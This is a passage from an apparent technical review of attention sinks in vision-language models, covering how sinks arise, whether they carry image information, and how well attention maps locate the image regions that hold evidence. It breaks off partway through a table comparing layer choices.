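The value also affects accuracy. Copying only the key lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 35 points on one benchmark and 41 on another, while copying the key and value together did not lower it. This would be expected if a sink needs a harmless value, since a token with an ordinary value and 76% of the attention would dominate the output with its own content. The comparison is imperfect because the token received only about 44% of the attention when Zhu and colleagues copied both.

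The same direction affects ordinary tokens to a lesser degree. The score of any token splits into a part that depends on $\hat u$ and a part that does not:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j^{\perp}+(q_i\cdot\hat u)(k_j\cdot\hat u)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $k_j^{\perp}$ is the key with its component along $\hat u$ removed. Zhu and colleagues enlarged the component along $\hat u$ in one randomly chosen image or question token at a time. In all four models they tested, tokens gained attention on average when this component was positive and lost it when the component was negative. Part of the ranking among ordinary image tokens therefore comes from how their keys happen to lie relative to the text sink. The key edit does not correct for this, because it changes only the tokens above the threshold.

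### Where the freed attention goes

When Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks with the key edit and let softmax redistribute the freed attention, most of it went to the text sink, and attention on the target object did not change. The text sink's share of the question's attention rose from 57% to 67% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 44% to 65% in InternVL3.5-8B. Across the four models, the increase ranged from 10 to 21 percentage points. Visual attention redistribution, the method of Kang and colleagues, is instead designed to send the freed attention to other image tokens.

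Zhang and colleagues describe the attention on visual attention sinks as "borrowed" from the text sink. Much of this result follows from softmax, which scales up the attention on every remaining token by the same factor when one is removed. Suppose the text sink has 57% of a head's attention, the visual attention sinks have 15% and the object has 0.2%. Removing the visual attention sinks raises the text sink to 67% and the object to 0.24%. Any token that already had most of the attention would have gained most of the freed attention, even without a special connection to the visual attention sinks.

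The result still suggests that the sinks draw attention mostly from heads that don't find the target object. Softmax redistributes attention only within a head, so if the sinks had taken it in heads that otherwise attend to the object, the object would have gained a good deal. A head-by-head comparison at the peak layer supports this. Heads that give about 80% of their image attention to sinks give the object only a tenth of the uniform share, while some of the heads that give sinks less than half give the object 10 to 30 times the uniform share.

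### When the text sink is out of reach

In most of Gemma-4's layers, the question cannot attend to the text sink because attention is limited to a sliding window of recent tokens. An image takes up about 1,080 tokens, which is enough to push all the text before it out of the question's window. In these layers, the image receives 51% to 60% of the question's attention, and the strongest image token alone receives 10% to 21%.

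Zhang and colleagues shrank the images to 261 tokens so that the whole prompt fit in the window. The text before the image then received 37% to 49% of the question's attention, while the image's share fell to 14% to 19% and the strongest image token's share to 3% to 7%. This suggests that image tokens in Gemma-4 serve as sinks in place of text that the question tokens can't attend to.

Image sinks seem to replace the text before the image as a whole, more than the text sink in particular. With smaller images, attention spread over that text, and the text sink received little of it. In two of the three Gemma-4 models, the strongest image token also kept about the same share of the attention within the image, so that attention stayed concentrated on a few patches. Shrinking an image also removes detail, which may account for some of the change.

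Zhu and colleagues saw a similar substitution among text tokens. When they blocked only the text sink, another template token's share of the attention rose from under 0.1% to between 26% and 52% in three of their four models. Models that rely on a sink can apparently form another one quickly. In two of those three models, the blocked sink was the first token. With it blocked, the second token can attend only to itself, which is the condition that Kiya and colleagues found to produce sinks.

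Unlike the others, Gemma-4's image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, so the attention they receive contributes to the output. The idea that a head attending to a sink does nothing therefore does not fit them.

### Sinks that come from the encoder

In a vision encoder, every patch can attend to every other, so no patch has the special position of a language model's first token. Encoders still produce high-norm patches, and Luo and colleagues found that these carry over into the language model. Across 300 image-question pairs in LLaVA-1.5-7B, patches with larger norms in the encoder tended to receive more attention as image tokens while the model wrote its answer, a relationship the architecture does not require.

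In the second-to-last layer of the language model, these tokens have their extreme values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, rather than in the two dimensions where the text sink has them. Those two were already extreme before the model learned to work with images, and the other three became extreme only afterward.

Choi and colleagues describe the same tokens differently. They found evenly raised values rather than spikes where the tokens enter the language model, because the projector spreads the encoder's single spike over all its outputs. Both descriptions can be right, since they concern opposite ends of the language model. The layers in between would then have to turn a vector with evenly large values into one with three spikes. Tracing the values layer by layer could show whether this happens.

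Luo's account and Zhang's account therefore mostly explain different tokens, and LLaVA-1.5 has both kinds. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but differ greatly in sink attention, so the encoder can't explain that difference. Zhang and colleagues did not include LLaVA-1.5 among their ten models, so their experiments don't show whether encoder sinks attract attention through the text-sink direction. They might, because the key matrix combines all dimensions of the hidden state, and different spikes can produce similar keys. If they don't, the key edit would leave encoder sinks in the map.

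One remedy is to add registers to the encoder. These extra tokens can absorb this attention in place of image patches. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) cautions that registers are still positions in the sequence and can become sinks themselves.

### Does position encoding create sinks?

Another explanation starts from rotary position encoding, which most current language models use to represent word order. It rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so their dot product depends on how far apart the tokens are. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) traces concentrations of extreme values in queries and keys to this rotation. Ruscio (2025) argues that the first token becomes a sink because it alone receives no rotation, which makes it a convenient fixed target.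 *What Drives Attention Sinks?* (2026), by Xiaofeng Zhang and a separate group of colleagues, applies the idea to images. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, it attributes visual attention sinks to rotary decay, the tendency of scores to fall with distance.

The argument from the missing rotation is weak because attention scores depend only on the distance between tokens. Adding 100 to every position number would give the first token a rotation like all the others, but would leave every attention weight unchanged.

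Kiya and colleagues tested the rotary account by giving the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama-2-7B and from 82% to 79% in Qwen2-7B, and none of the five models showed a larger fall than Qwen2-7B. They changed only the key's rotation and tested only text models, so the test does not rule out every contribution from rotary encoding.

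The causal rule isn't the whole explanation either. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision encoder on sequences of image patches followed by a caption. The patches could attend to one another in both directions, so the first patch wasn't forced to attend only to itself, which is the restriction Kiya and colleagues identified. The first patch still absorbed most of the attention.

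These accounts differ on why the first token becomes a sink, but they are compatible with the finding that a visual attention sink has a key similar to the text sink's. Zhu and colleagues copied keys after the positional rotation, so the copied keys already included any effect of position. Pixtral's sink has a fixed location, which suggests that position may also help determine which image token becomes a sink.

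### Gated attention

If sinks arise because a head cannot output nothing, a head with an off switch should not need one. Gated attention provides such a switch. In the version that Fang and colleagues use, a layer computes the ordinary attention output $A$ and multiplies it, number by number, by a gate:

$$G=\sigma(XW_g+b_g),\qquad \tilde A=G\odot A$$

Here $X$ contains the hidden states, $W_g$ and $b_g$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 makes the head's output for that token close to zero, regardless of which tokens the head attended to.

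*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models trained with gated attention on 3.5 trillion tokens have no attention sink. This works only if the gates depend on the current token and are close to zero much of the time. In Fang and colleagues' vision encoder, gating reduced the attention on the first patch, and text tokens attended more to the image in the deeper layers.

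Newer models can still have sinks. Kiya and colleagues name Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as recent designs that reflect an effort to reduce them, but Gemma-4, released in 2026, has some of the strongest visual attention sinks that Zhang and colleagues measured. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also finds sink tokens in models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less computation. The sink tokens' activations rank lower and less consistently in these hybrid models, which could make sinks harder to detect from hidden states alone.

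Both gating results concern the first token of a sequence, not visual attention sinks inside a gated language model. If these visual sinks depend on the same key direction as the text sink, gating should largely remove both. Encoder sinks might remain, since a gate in the language model doesn't prevent high-norm patches from forming in an ungated encoder.

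## Whether sink tokens carry information

Kang and colleagues treat visual attention sinks as tokens that a model doesn't need. Luo and colleagues found that the sinks from the vision encoder contain a rough summary of the image, which helps the model answer some questions. Experiments support both positions, and the results conflict less than they seem to because the two groups measured different things on largely different tokens.

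### Attention, contribution and content

What an image token adds to a text token's hidden state, its contribution, depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Kang and colleagues compute it for one head as

$$c_{ij}=\lVert \alpha_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert x_j W_{OV}\rVert$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of image token $j$ as it enters the layer. The matrix $W_{OV}$ turns it into a value vector and then into a vector the same size as the hidden state. The double bars stand for length.

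Suppose that in the photograph of the woman on the phone, a sink token in the sky gets a weight of 0.6 and its transformed value has length 0.1, while a token on the phone gets a weight of 0.05 and its transformed value has length 2. The sink contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the phone token contributes 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The sink would be twelve times as bright on an attention map but would change the hidden state less.

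A token can make a large contribution without containing any information about the image, as a sink would if it added the same long vector for every photograph. Conversely, a sink's hidden state might encode that the scene is a street with one person in it, while $W_{OV}$ shrinks that information to almost nothing. To find out what a token contains, researchers decode its vector into words or train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the image from the vector.

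### Blocking the sinks

Kang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the image. At every layer, they stopped text tokens from attending to any image token above the sink-dimension threshold. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they instead blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens. Sinks also had a much lower average contribution than other image tokens.

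The comparison with random tokens is weaker than it looks because Kang and colleagues drew new random tokens at each layer, while the sinks are mostly the same few tokens from layer to layer. Choi and colleagues count about seven language-model sinks per layer in this model. Drawing seven random tokens at each of 32 layers would select about a third of the 576 image tokens at least once. Kang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and add that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Their mask also doesn't stop other image tokens from attending to the sinks and passing on any information from them.

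Zhang and colleagues measured contributions in newer models, at each model's peak layer. They compared the length of the sinks' combined contribution with the length of the head's whole output, and the direction of the output with and without the sinks. The last column gives the difference in direction as an approximate angle.

| Model | Sinks' share of the image's attention | Sinks' contribution relative to the output | Text sink's contribution relative to the output | Turn in the output without the sinks |
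|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6° |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0.13 | 0.52 | 8° |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 3° |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 11° |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 1.20 | 0.00 | 48° |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 66° |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 0.00 | 89° |

In the first four models, image sinks receive 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contribute only 3% to 16% of the output. This gap is partly an artefact, because the first figure is a share of the attention on the image alone, while the second is measured against the head's whole output, including the part from text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the image sinks raised the text sink's share of attention from 57% to 67%, which implies that the image sinks had received very roughly 15% of all attention. Their 11% contribution to the output is not far below that.

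The value vectors are better evidence. In these four models, a sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as the median image token's. It also points in a similar direction to the text sink's, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with −0.1 for a typical image token. A sink therefore mostly adds a little more of what the text sink already supplies. The rest could be specific to the image, but the vector is too short for that part to change much.

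### What the key edit does to the answers

The key edit changes a sink's key to remove its unusual pull on attention. This also affects the indirect route, since image tokens attend to one another through the same keys. On V\*, accuracy stayed at 73% in the two larger Qwen3-VL models and at 50% in Pixtral-12B. It fell from 71% to 68% in InternVL3.5-8B, or by about six of the 191 questions. For comparison, two runs of the unedited Qwen3-VL-2B differed by two points. Each of the four models gave the same answer with and without the edit on 94% to 99% of the questions.

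Accuracy can stay the same while a model's confidence changes, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the probabilities for the first word of the answer. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It was between 0.001 and 0.004 for the four models. If a model chose between two options and gave one of them 90%, a divergence of 0.004 would mean a drop to about 87%. The divergence also stayed at a few thousandths throughout reasoning traces of up to 192 tokens from InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B.

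The edit substantially lowered accuracy in one model, Qwen3-VL-2B, by 7 points on V\* and by 13 to 14 on HR-Bench. But this is also the model in which the edit creates a new sink in an early layer. When Zhang and colleagues did not edit the early layers, accuracy on V\* returned to 65%, within a point of the second unedited run. The loss came from this flaw in the edit, so it is not evidence that the original sinks mattered.

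In another test, the researchers kept only a quarter of Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens from a certain layer on. They chose the tokens using either the unmodified attention map, which kept the sinks, or the cleaned map, which dropped them. Both selections gave the same answers as the model with all its image tokens. Since removing three quarters of the image tokens at that layer had no effect, this test could hardly have detected a useful sink.

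These results show that the extra attention on sinks is unnecessary for the questions in V\* and HR-Bench, but sink tokens may still carry information. The edit leaves a sink's value in place, and text tokens can still attend to it as they would to any other image token. Both benchmarks also ask about small details, so a summary of the whole scene would help little even if a sink contained one.

### Gemma-4

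The three Gemma-4 models don't fit this pattern. Their sinks have values of ordinary size and supply most of the output in their layers. Some contributions in the table exceed 1 because the other tokens partly cancel them. Without the sinks, the output of Gemma-4-E2B points in a direction almost unrelated to the original.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4 does read its image sinks, citing the effect of the key edit as further evidence. On V\*, the KL divergence reached 0.53 in Gemma-4-12B. In the two-option example, a divergence of that size would lower the favoured answer's probability from 90% to about 41%. Accuracy fell by three points, and 15% of the answers changed.

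However, the edit barely removed the sinks in this model. The largest share of the image's attention received by any one token fell only from 15% to 13%. Fewer than half the tokens that the key test flags at Gemma-4's peak layer are sinks, so some of the change in the answers may come from edits to ordinary tokens. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, where the sinks are just as strong, the same edit produced a divergence of only 0.002. Zhang and colleagues have not identified the reason.

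The contributions are therefore stronger evidence than the 0.53. They show that the attention output in these layers depends on the sinks, but a long vector that was the same for every image would produce the same numbers. It is still unknown whether Gemma-4 gets any information about the image from its sinks.

### What encoder sinks contain

Luo and colleagues studied what encoder sinks contain. They took LLaVA's image tokens for 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people, and passed them through the language model with attention to the image switched off, so that no token could pick up information from another. They then recorded the words each token produced. The encoder sinks mostly produced words for the main object, and other image tokens did so far less often.

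They also trained linear probes on the output of two vision encoders. One input was the average of an image's sink vectors and the other the average of five random non-sink vectors. These are the results for CLIP, the kind of encoder in LLaVA-1.5:

| What the probe had to predict | Guessing | Non-sinks | Encoder sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the only object (10 classes) | 10% | 51% | 87% |
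| Brightness (4 levels) | 25% | 36% | 65% |
| Number of objects (1 to 4) | 25% | 45% | 56% |
| Quadrant that contains the object | 25% | 30% | 31% |

An encoder sink evidently contains a good deal of information about what is in the picture but very little about where it is. Even if a model attends to an encoder sink and uses it to detect that there is a cat, the bright square on the attention map doesn't show where the cat is.

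Five random tokens are a weak baseline, though, since in many photographs most of them will cover background. The probes show that an encoder sink contains more information than the average patch, but it may contain nothing that the other 570 or so image tokens lack.

To see whether the summary is useful, Luo and colleagues gave the language model either only the encoder sinks or only the other image tokens. They collected 600 questions from five benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much each question depended on the whole scene. With only the sinks, the model did well on the questions Luo and colleagues call global. On local questions, which combine a complex image with a request for detail, the model did better without the sinks.

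A few vectors can thus replace the whole image for some purposes. But the label "global" depends only on how simple the image is, so the group can include any question about a plain diagram. The result is less impressive if the model could answer many of these questions with no image at all.

Luo and colleagues also moved the encoder sinks to the front of the image sequence, where all later image tokens can attend to them. Four models gained between 0.4 and 1.8 points on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. On more general benchmarks, the average gain was between 0.02 and 0.42 points. The summary in the sinks seems to help a little, mostly when the image is simple.

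### Sinks from the language model have content too

Choi and colleagues found that both encoder sinks and language-model sinks carry information. They trained probes at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The probes had to predict the number of objects, the size of the largest one, and which colours and shapes were present. They predicted all four better from either kind of sink than from a sample of five ordinary tokens, most clearly for the number of objects. Accuracy held steady or rose towards the last layers, although ordinary tokens gradually caught up on colour and shape.

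A probe could find information in language-model sinks even if those sinks contribute almost nothing. The probe can learn to magnify small differences between hidden states. The attention step instead rescales the hidden state and then applies fixed matrices. In a sink, the rescaling shrinks everything except the few extreme values, so information could be present in the hidden state but almost absent from the value vector. Nobody has tested this account step by step, but it would reconcile Choi and colleagues' probe results with the small contributions that Kang and colleagues measured in the same model.

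### Turning encoder sinks up and down

Choi and colleagues then asked whether LLaVA-1.5-7B uses encoder sinks. They changed one layer at a time, multiplying the keys of the encoder sinks by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and the keys of all other image tokens by $1-\rho$. They tried eleven values of $\rho$ in each of the 32 layers and reported the best one for each task.

Most tasks came from MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark. On its fine-grained perception questions, the best setting raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points. On logical reasoning, it added up to 7.1 points in the early layers but slightly lowered accuracy in the late ones. On coarse perception, which concerns the image as a whole, every setting lowered accuracy in every layer. Choi and colleagues conclude that sinks help with understanding the overall scene but can interfere with perceiving detail, which agrees with Luo and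 colleagues.

There are several reasons to discount these figures. LLaVA-1.5 starts at 24.7% on fine-grained perception and 27.7% on logical reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The best of eleven settings, chosen on the test questions themselves, will usually beat such a baseline through luck. Choi and colleagues repeated the sweep at seven layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which scores 61.9% on MMStar against 33.3% for LLaVA-1.5. The best settings for that model gained no more than about three points on any task.

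The intervention also changes more than the balance between sinks and other tokens. No value of $\rho$ reproduces the original model, and at 0.5 all the image keys shrink by half, which changes how attention is divided between image and text. Shrinking a key can also increase the attention its token receives. If a token's score is −4, multiplying its key by 0.1 raises the score to −0.4 and multiplies the token's weight relative to unchanged tokens by about 37.

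In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues avoided choosing $\rho$ on the test questions by training a small network, or gate, to set it for each input. They trained it on 10,000 general examples without task labels. A gate in the best layer raised scores by 0.7 points on MMStar and by 2.1 on CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial judgement. Gates in five layers raised them by 1.6 and 3.1 points. The gate in the best layer set $\rho$ to about 0.05 for questions about counting and spatial relations, and to between 0.30 and 0.45 for the tasks in MMStar.

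The gate turned encoder sinks down almost completely for counting, although the number of objects was what sinks encoded best relative to ordinary tokens in the CLEVR probes. A model does not necessarily make good use of the information in a token's hidden state. On coarse perception, the best fixed setting lost nearly two points or more in every layer, but the gate in layer 19 made none of the ten tasks worse, which casts doubt on that result. The set-up of the sweep may account for part of the loss.

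### How much of the dispute remains

Separating the two kinds of sink resolves much of the disagreement between Kang and Luo. Kang and colleagues' rule misses most encoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5, so the mask on POPE should have left them in place. Its small effect is therefore no evidence that encoder sinks are useless. Zhang and colleagues did not sort sinks by origin, but they used questions about detail, and Luo and colleagues also found that encoder sinks don't help with such questions.

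A sink's origin doesn't fully settle whether it carries information. Gemma-4's sinks seem to arise in the language model, yet their contributions are large. The two kinds are also harder to tell apart in LLaVA-OneVision-7B than in LLaVA-1.5. Choi and colleagues found that the tokens that later become language-model sinks already stand out when they leave OneVision's encoder. By layer 4 of the language model, both kinds have an extreme value at the same position, so a rule based only on that position would treat them as one group.

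Which kind of sink a method adjusts also seems to matter little. When Choi and colleagues gave language-model sinks their own multiplier in the sweep, the average gain was only 0.2 points higher than with the two-way split. They think this suggests that both kinds hold much the same information about the scene. It could equally mean that LLaVA-1.5 makes little use of that information in either.

Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested removing sinks on questions about single objects and small details, while the argument that sinks are useful rests on questions about whole scenes. The experiments so far therefore don't compare the two positions on the same kind of question. Blocking each kind of sink separately on whole-scene questions, with a no-image condition for comparison, would show whether a model depends on the summary in its sinks or can get the same information from the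 rest of the image.

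## What a core region is and how well attention locates it

A core region is the part of an image that holds the evidence for the answer, or for the word the model is writing. In the photograph of the woman on the phone, the core region for "What is the woman holding?" is the phone and the hand around it. The core region is harder to locate for many other questions, and researchers who test attention maps have used different definitions of it.

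### Four meanings of "core region"

"Core region" can refer to the object in the question, the object named by the current word, the evidence for the answer, or whatever stands out in the picture. These differ even in the easy example. The question mentions the woman. If the model replies "She is holding a phone", "She" also refers to the woman, and only the last word names the phone. The evidence is the phone and the hand, while the most striking part of the photograph is probably the woman's face. A map that highlights her face covers a striking part of the object in the question but misses the evidence.

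Half of POPE's questions are about objects that aren't in the image. If a photograph contains no phone, the evidence for answering "no" to "Is there a phone?" is every place where a phone might be, or even the whole picture. Attention spread thinly over the image could be exactly right, but a test based on bounding boxes can't score it as correct because there is no box around a missing object. High attention on an empty hand is also ambiguous, since the model may have ruled out a likely place or mistaken something there for a phone.

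Counting causes a different problem. For "How many people are there?", the evidence is every person, so a map that highlights only one of them is incomplete. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses questions for which the data set marks a region of the image and asks how many objects of that kind there are. A model has to identify the object in the marked region and then search the rest of the image for others.

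The prompt "Describe this image" mentions no object. Individual words in the caption can still have their own core regions, though words like "while" have none. The region moves from the woman to the phone to the street as the caption proceeds, and a map averaged over the whole caption mixes these regions.

The data sets that researchers use to score attention maps avoid most of these difficulties:

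| Data set | What the box surrounds | Meaning of "core region" |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | The object that a short phrase describes | Object in the question |
| V\* | The small object in question | Object in the question, which usually holds the evidence too |
| TextVQA | The printed text that contains the answer | Evidence |
| VisualCoT | The area that annotators marked as evidence | Evidence |

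In all four, the target is in the picture and fits in a box, so good scores on them don't show that attention finds the evidence needed to answer "no", count objects or describe a scene.

### How to score a map

The simplest score is the share of images whose most-attended token lies inside the target box. It is also the strictest, because an image counts as a miss if even one sink outside the box gets more attention than every token inside it. V\*'s target boxes are so small that a randomly picked token would land inside the box only about once in 300 tries.

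Another approach turns the map into a box and measures its overlap with the target box by intersection over union (IoU). A prediction usually counts as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. Two boxes of the same size have an IoU of 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

A third score checks whether a crop around the most-attended area contains the target. Zhang and colleagues use a window one-third as wide and one-third as high as the image, and count a hit if it contains the centre of a target box. The window covers a ninth of the image, so a randomly placed one would hit about 11% of targets if they were spread evenly. A randomly placed window would hit a target in the exact centre 25% of the time, and a window fixed at the centre would always hit it. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a fair test should report how well a central crop does.

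Some scores use the whole attention map. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the AUC to measure how well attention ranks evidence patches above the rest. Sinks barely lower this score. Suppose an image has 576 tokens, and the 20 that cover the evidence receive more attention than all the others except seven sinks. The AUC is then 98.7 out of 100, although the most-attended token lies outside the evidence. A researcher who uses the AUC and one who checks only the most-attended token could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same layer locates the evidence.

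A good score also means little if a map that ignores the question would score as well. An experiment by Song and Yoo shows that this could happen. They raised the attention scores of selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13B and chose the tokens in three ways. One used CLIP to compare each patch with the question. The other two used the vision encoders ViT and DINOv3 to select what stood out in the image, without giving them the question. On TextVQA, accuracy rose by 6.4 points with CLIP, 6.4 with ViT and 6.0 with DINOv3. On GQA, it rose by 3.9 points with ViT and only 1.0 with CLIP.

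Song and Yoo chose the best layer for each benchmark by testing on that same benchmark, which inflates all these gains. But comparing the selections is still informative, and boosting random tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model did not improve accuracy. On such benchmarks, the evidence seems to often be in a part of the picture that stands out anyway.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) builds a question-blind baseline into the attention map. It divides each patch's attention under the real question $q$ by its attention under a generic prompt $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues behind the key edit.

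$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q)=\frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

Suppose a sink receives a weight of 0.20 under both prompts, and a token on the phone receives 0.004 under the question and 0.001 under the generic prompt. The sink's relative attention is 1 and the phone's is 4, so the phone stands out. But a general description of this photograph would probably mention the phone, which would raise the denominator and hide the phone's importance. Dividing by very small weights can also make an irrelevant patch look important.

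They tested four models on the 4,370 questions in TextVQA's validation set. For each question, they divided the relative attention inside the target box by the average for all boxes of the same size in that image. The mean ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers of every model, including on questions the model answered wrongly.

This shows that attention favours the right area, but a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the area receives most of the attention. If a box covers 0.5% of the image, a ratio of 3 means it receives roughly 1.5% of the relative attention. Several other places could still receive more.

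### What the sinks hide

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the most-attended token lies in V\*'s target boxes before and after the key edit, which removes what makes a sink's key draw attention. The table also gives the result for each model's best single layer without the edit, and the share of crops that hit the target. The last three models have few or no sinks by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

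| Model | Top token in box, raw map | After key edit | Raw map, best layer | Crop hits, raw map | Crop hits, after key edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 80% | 22% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 8% | 89% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 62% | 80% | 88% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 0% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28% | 23% | 75% | 82% | 76% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 60% | 59% | 69% | 81% | 81% |
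| InternVL3-8B | 59% | 59% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

In the four models with sinks, the most-attended token was never in the target box before the edit, but was there on 16% to 72% of images afterwards. On those images, the target ranked first because the sinks no longer outranked it, not because it gained attention. The second token in the four-token example likewise ranks first once the first is set aside. The method doesn't guarantee this improvement, since the edit uses neither the target box nor the content of the correct answer.

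The zeros in the first column come from an average over many layers, which makes raw maps look worse than they are. In three of the four models, at least one layer's raw map puts the top token in the box on 62% to 82% of images. For those models, the key edit mostly makes the choice of layer matter less. In Pixtral, where the sink is present in almost every layer, no layer's raw map puts the top token in the box on any image. With the edit, the best layer does so on 45% of images.

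Choosing the right layer is hard without boxes, as the crop results show. Zhang and colleagues choose crops by averaging two layers near the middle of each model. With the raw map, Qwen3-VL-4B's crops hit the target 8% of the time, less than the 11% expected from random placement, although one of its layers has a top-token score of 82%. This is probably because sinks appear at about this depth in Qwen3-VL, and a single sink can outweigh everything else in the average. The crop results cover only questions on which the model became uncertain while reasoning. For a question about two objects, finding one of them counts as a hit.

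A simpler remedy is to delete the brightest tokens from the map and leave the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 100 images, zeroing every token with more than 100 times the uniform share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the upper half of the layers, the top remaining token lay in the box on 20% of images, compared with 45% for the key edit. Lowering the threshold to 10 times the uniform share reduced this to 10%, because tokens on the target often have between 10 and 100 times that share and were deleted too.

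In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, the same masks reduced success from 62% to 50% and 5%, respectively. A token's brightness doesn't show whether it is a sink or part of the object in question, so removing tokens by brightness alone will often remove the object.

The edited map has its own bias toward the image border. In the late layers of every model, its top token falls on the outermost row or column several times more often than chance. The effect is strongest in Pixtral, where tokens next to the markers that end each image row have keys just below the threshold for the edit. At the middle layers that Zhang and colleagues use for Qwen3-VL, the border receives no more than its share.

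### Three heads that locate an object

Averaging attention over heads can hide the target even when sinks don't. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that three heads are enough to locate an object described by a phrase. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads.

Kang and colleagues choose the heads without using any target boxes. They run 1,000 pairs of images and phrases from RefCOCO's training set through the model and read the attention from the last text token, which can draw on the whole phrase. They keep only the heads that give the image a large enough share of their attention, at least 24% on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Then they look for compact maps. For each head, they mark the image tokens with above-average attention, group neighbouring ones into patches $C_1, C_2, \dots$ and compute the spatial entropy:

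$$H=-\sum_n P(C_n)\log P(C_n),\qquad P(C_n)=\frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m|C_m|}$$

Here $|C_n|$ is the number of tokens in a patch. A map with a single patch has an entropy of 0, and one with two equal patches has 0.69. Kang and colleagues record the ten heads with the lowest entropy for each image, then choose the three that appear most often across images as the localisation heads. To locate an object in a new picture, they smooth and add the three heads' maps, keep the tokens above the average, and draw a box around the largest patch.

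| Method on RefCOCO's validation set | Correct boxes (overlap of at least 0.5) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | 86.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, three heads | 73.2% |
| Shikra-7B, trained to locate objects | 87.0% |
| GroundVLP, the best earlier method without such training | 65.0% |

On a related task that scores the object's outline, the average score over ten models rose from 64.5 with one attention head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five. Since adding two more heads lowered the score this much, an average over all 1,024 is unlikely to show what the best ones contain.

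It also matters that the three heads stay the same for every image. When Kang and colleagues instead picked the three most compact maps separately for each image, LLaVA-1.5-13B's score fell from 87.2% to 67.4%. Compactness doesn't measure whether the attention is in the right place, and a sink can even produce a perfect compactness score. If one token takes 90% of the image's attention and the rest share the remainder evenly, only that token is above average, so the entropy is 0.

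The high scores show that attention in the selected heads depends on the phrase, but not that the model makes full use of those heads. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 2.9% of the time when asked to write box coordinates for phrases in RefCOCOg, a related data set with longer phrases, while its three selected heads scored 82.3%. The low score may partly reflect the format of the request, since newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL can write box coordinates directly. Kang and colleagues suggest that the heads may support text generation only indirectly. They also suspect that the heads' ability to locate regions comes from box coordinates in the training data, so training on captions and ordinary questions alone may not produce it.

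RefCOCO tests only the easiest meaning of "core region", because its phrases always describe an object that is present. ReasonSeg describes objects indirectly, for example by their use. On its test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention heads scored 48.7, about the same as the 48.8 scored by LISA-7B, a model trained to outline objects. Kang and colleagues' method used a separate segmentation model to draw the outlines from boxes.

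Localisation heads can fail when a phrase identifies an object by its position. Given a row of bananas and the phrase "third from right", a localisation head in the 13-billion-parameter model highlighted both the third and the fourth. The model has to use the other bananas to pick out the third, so the evidence in this case extends beyond the target box.

Kang and colleagues only examined attention maps, without removing any heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, which removed heads to test their effect, reports that about 1.7% to 2.6% of a model's heads match phrases to image regions, which would be 20 to 30 heads in a model with 1,152.

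The set of active heads can change with the wording of the question. Bi and colleagues compared nine versions of LLaVA on counting questions. Naming the object in the question activated heads that had given the image little attention, while drawing a box around the object in the picture changed almost nothing. Models from the same family shared most of their image-reading heads, but models from different families did not, so the three heads found in one model can't be reused in an unrelated one.

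### Which layers follow the question

Song and Yoo found that only the middle layers follow the prompt, but other studies give different locations, even for the same model.

| Study | Model | Basis for choosing the layer | Layers (of 32 in LLaVA, 36 in Qwen3-VL) |
|---|---|---|---|
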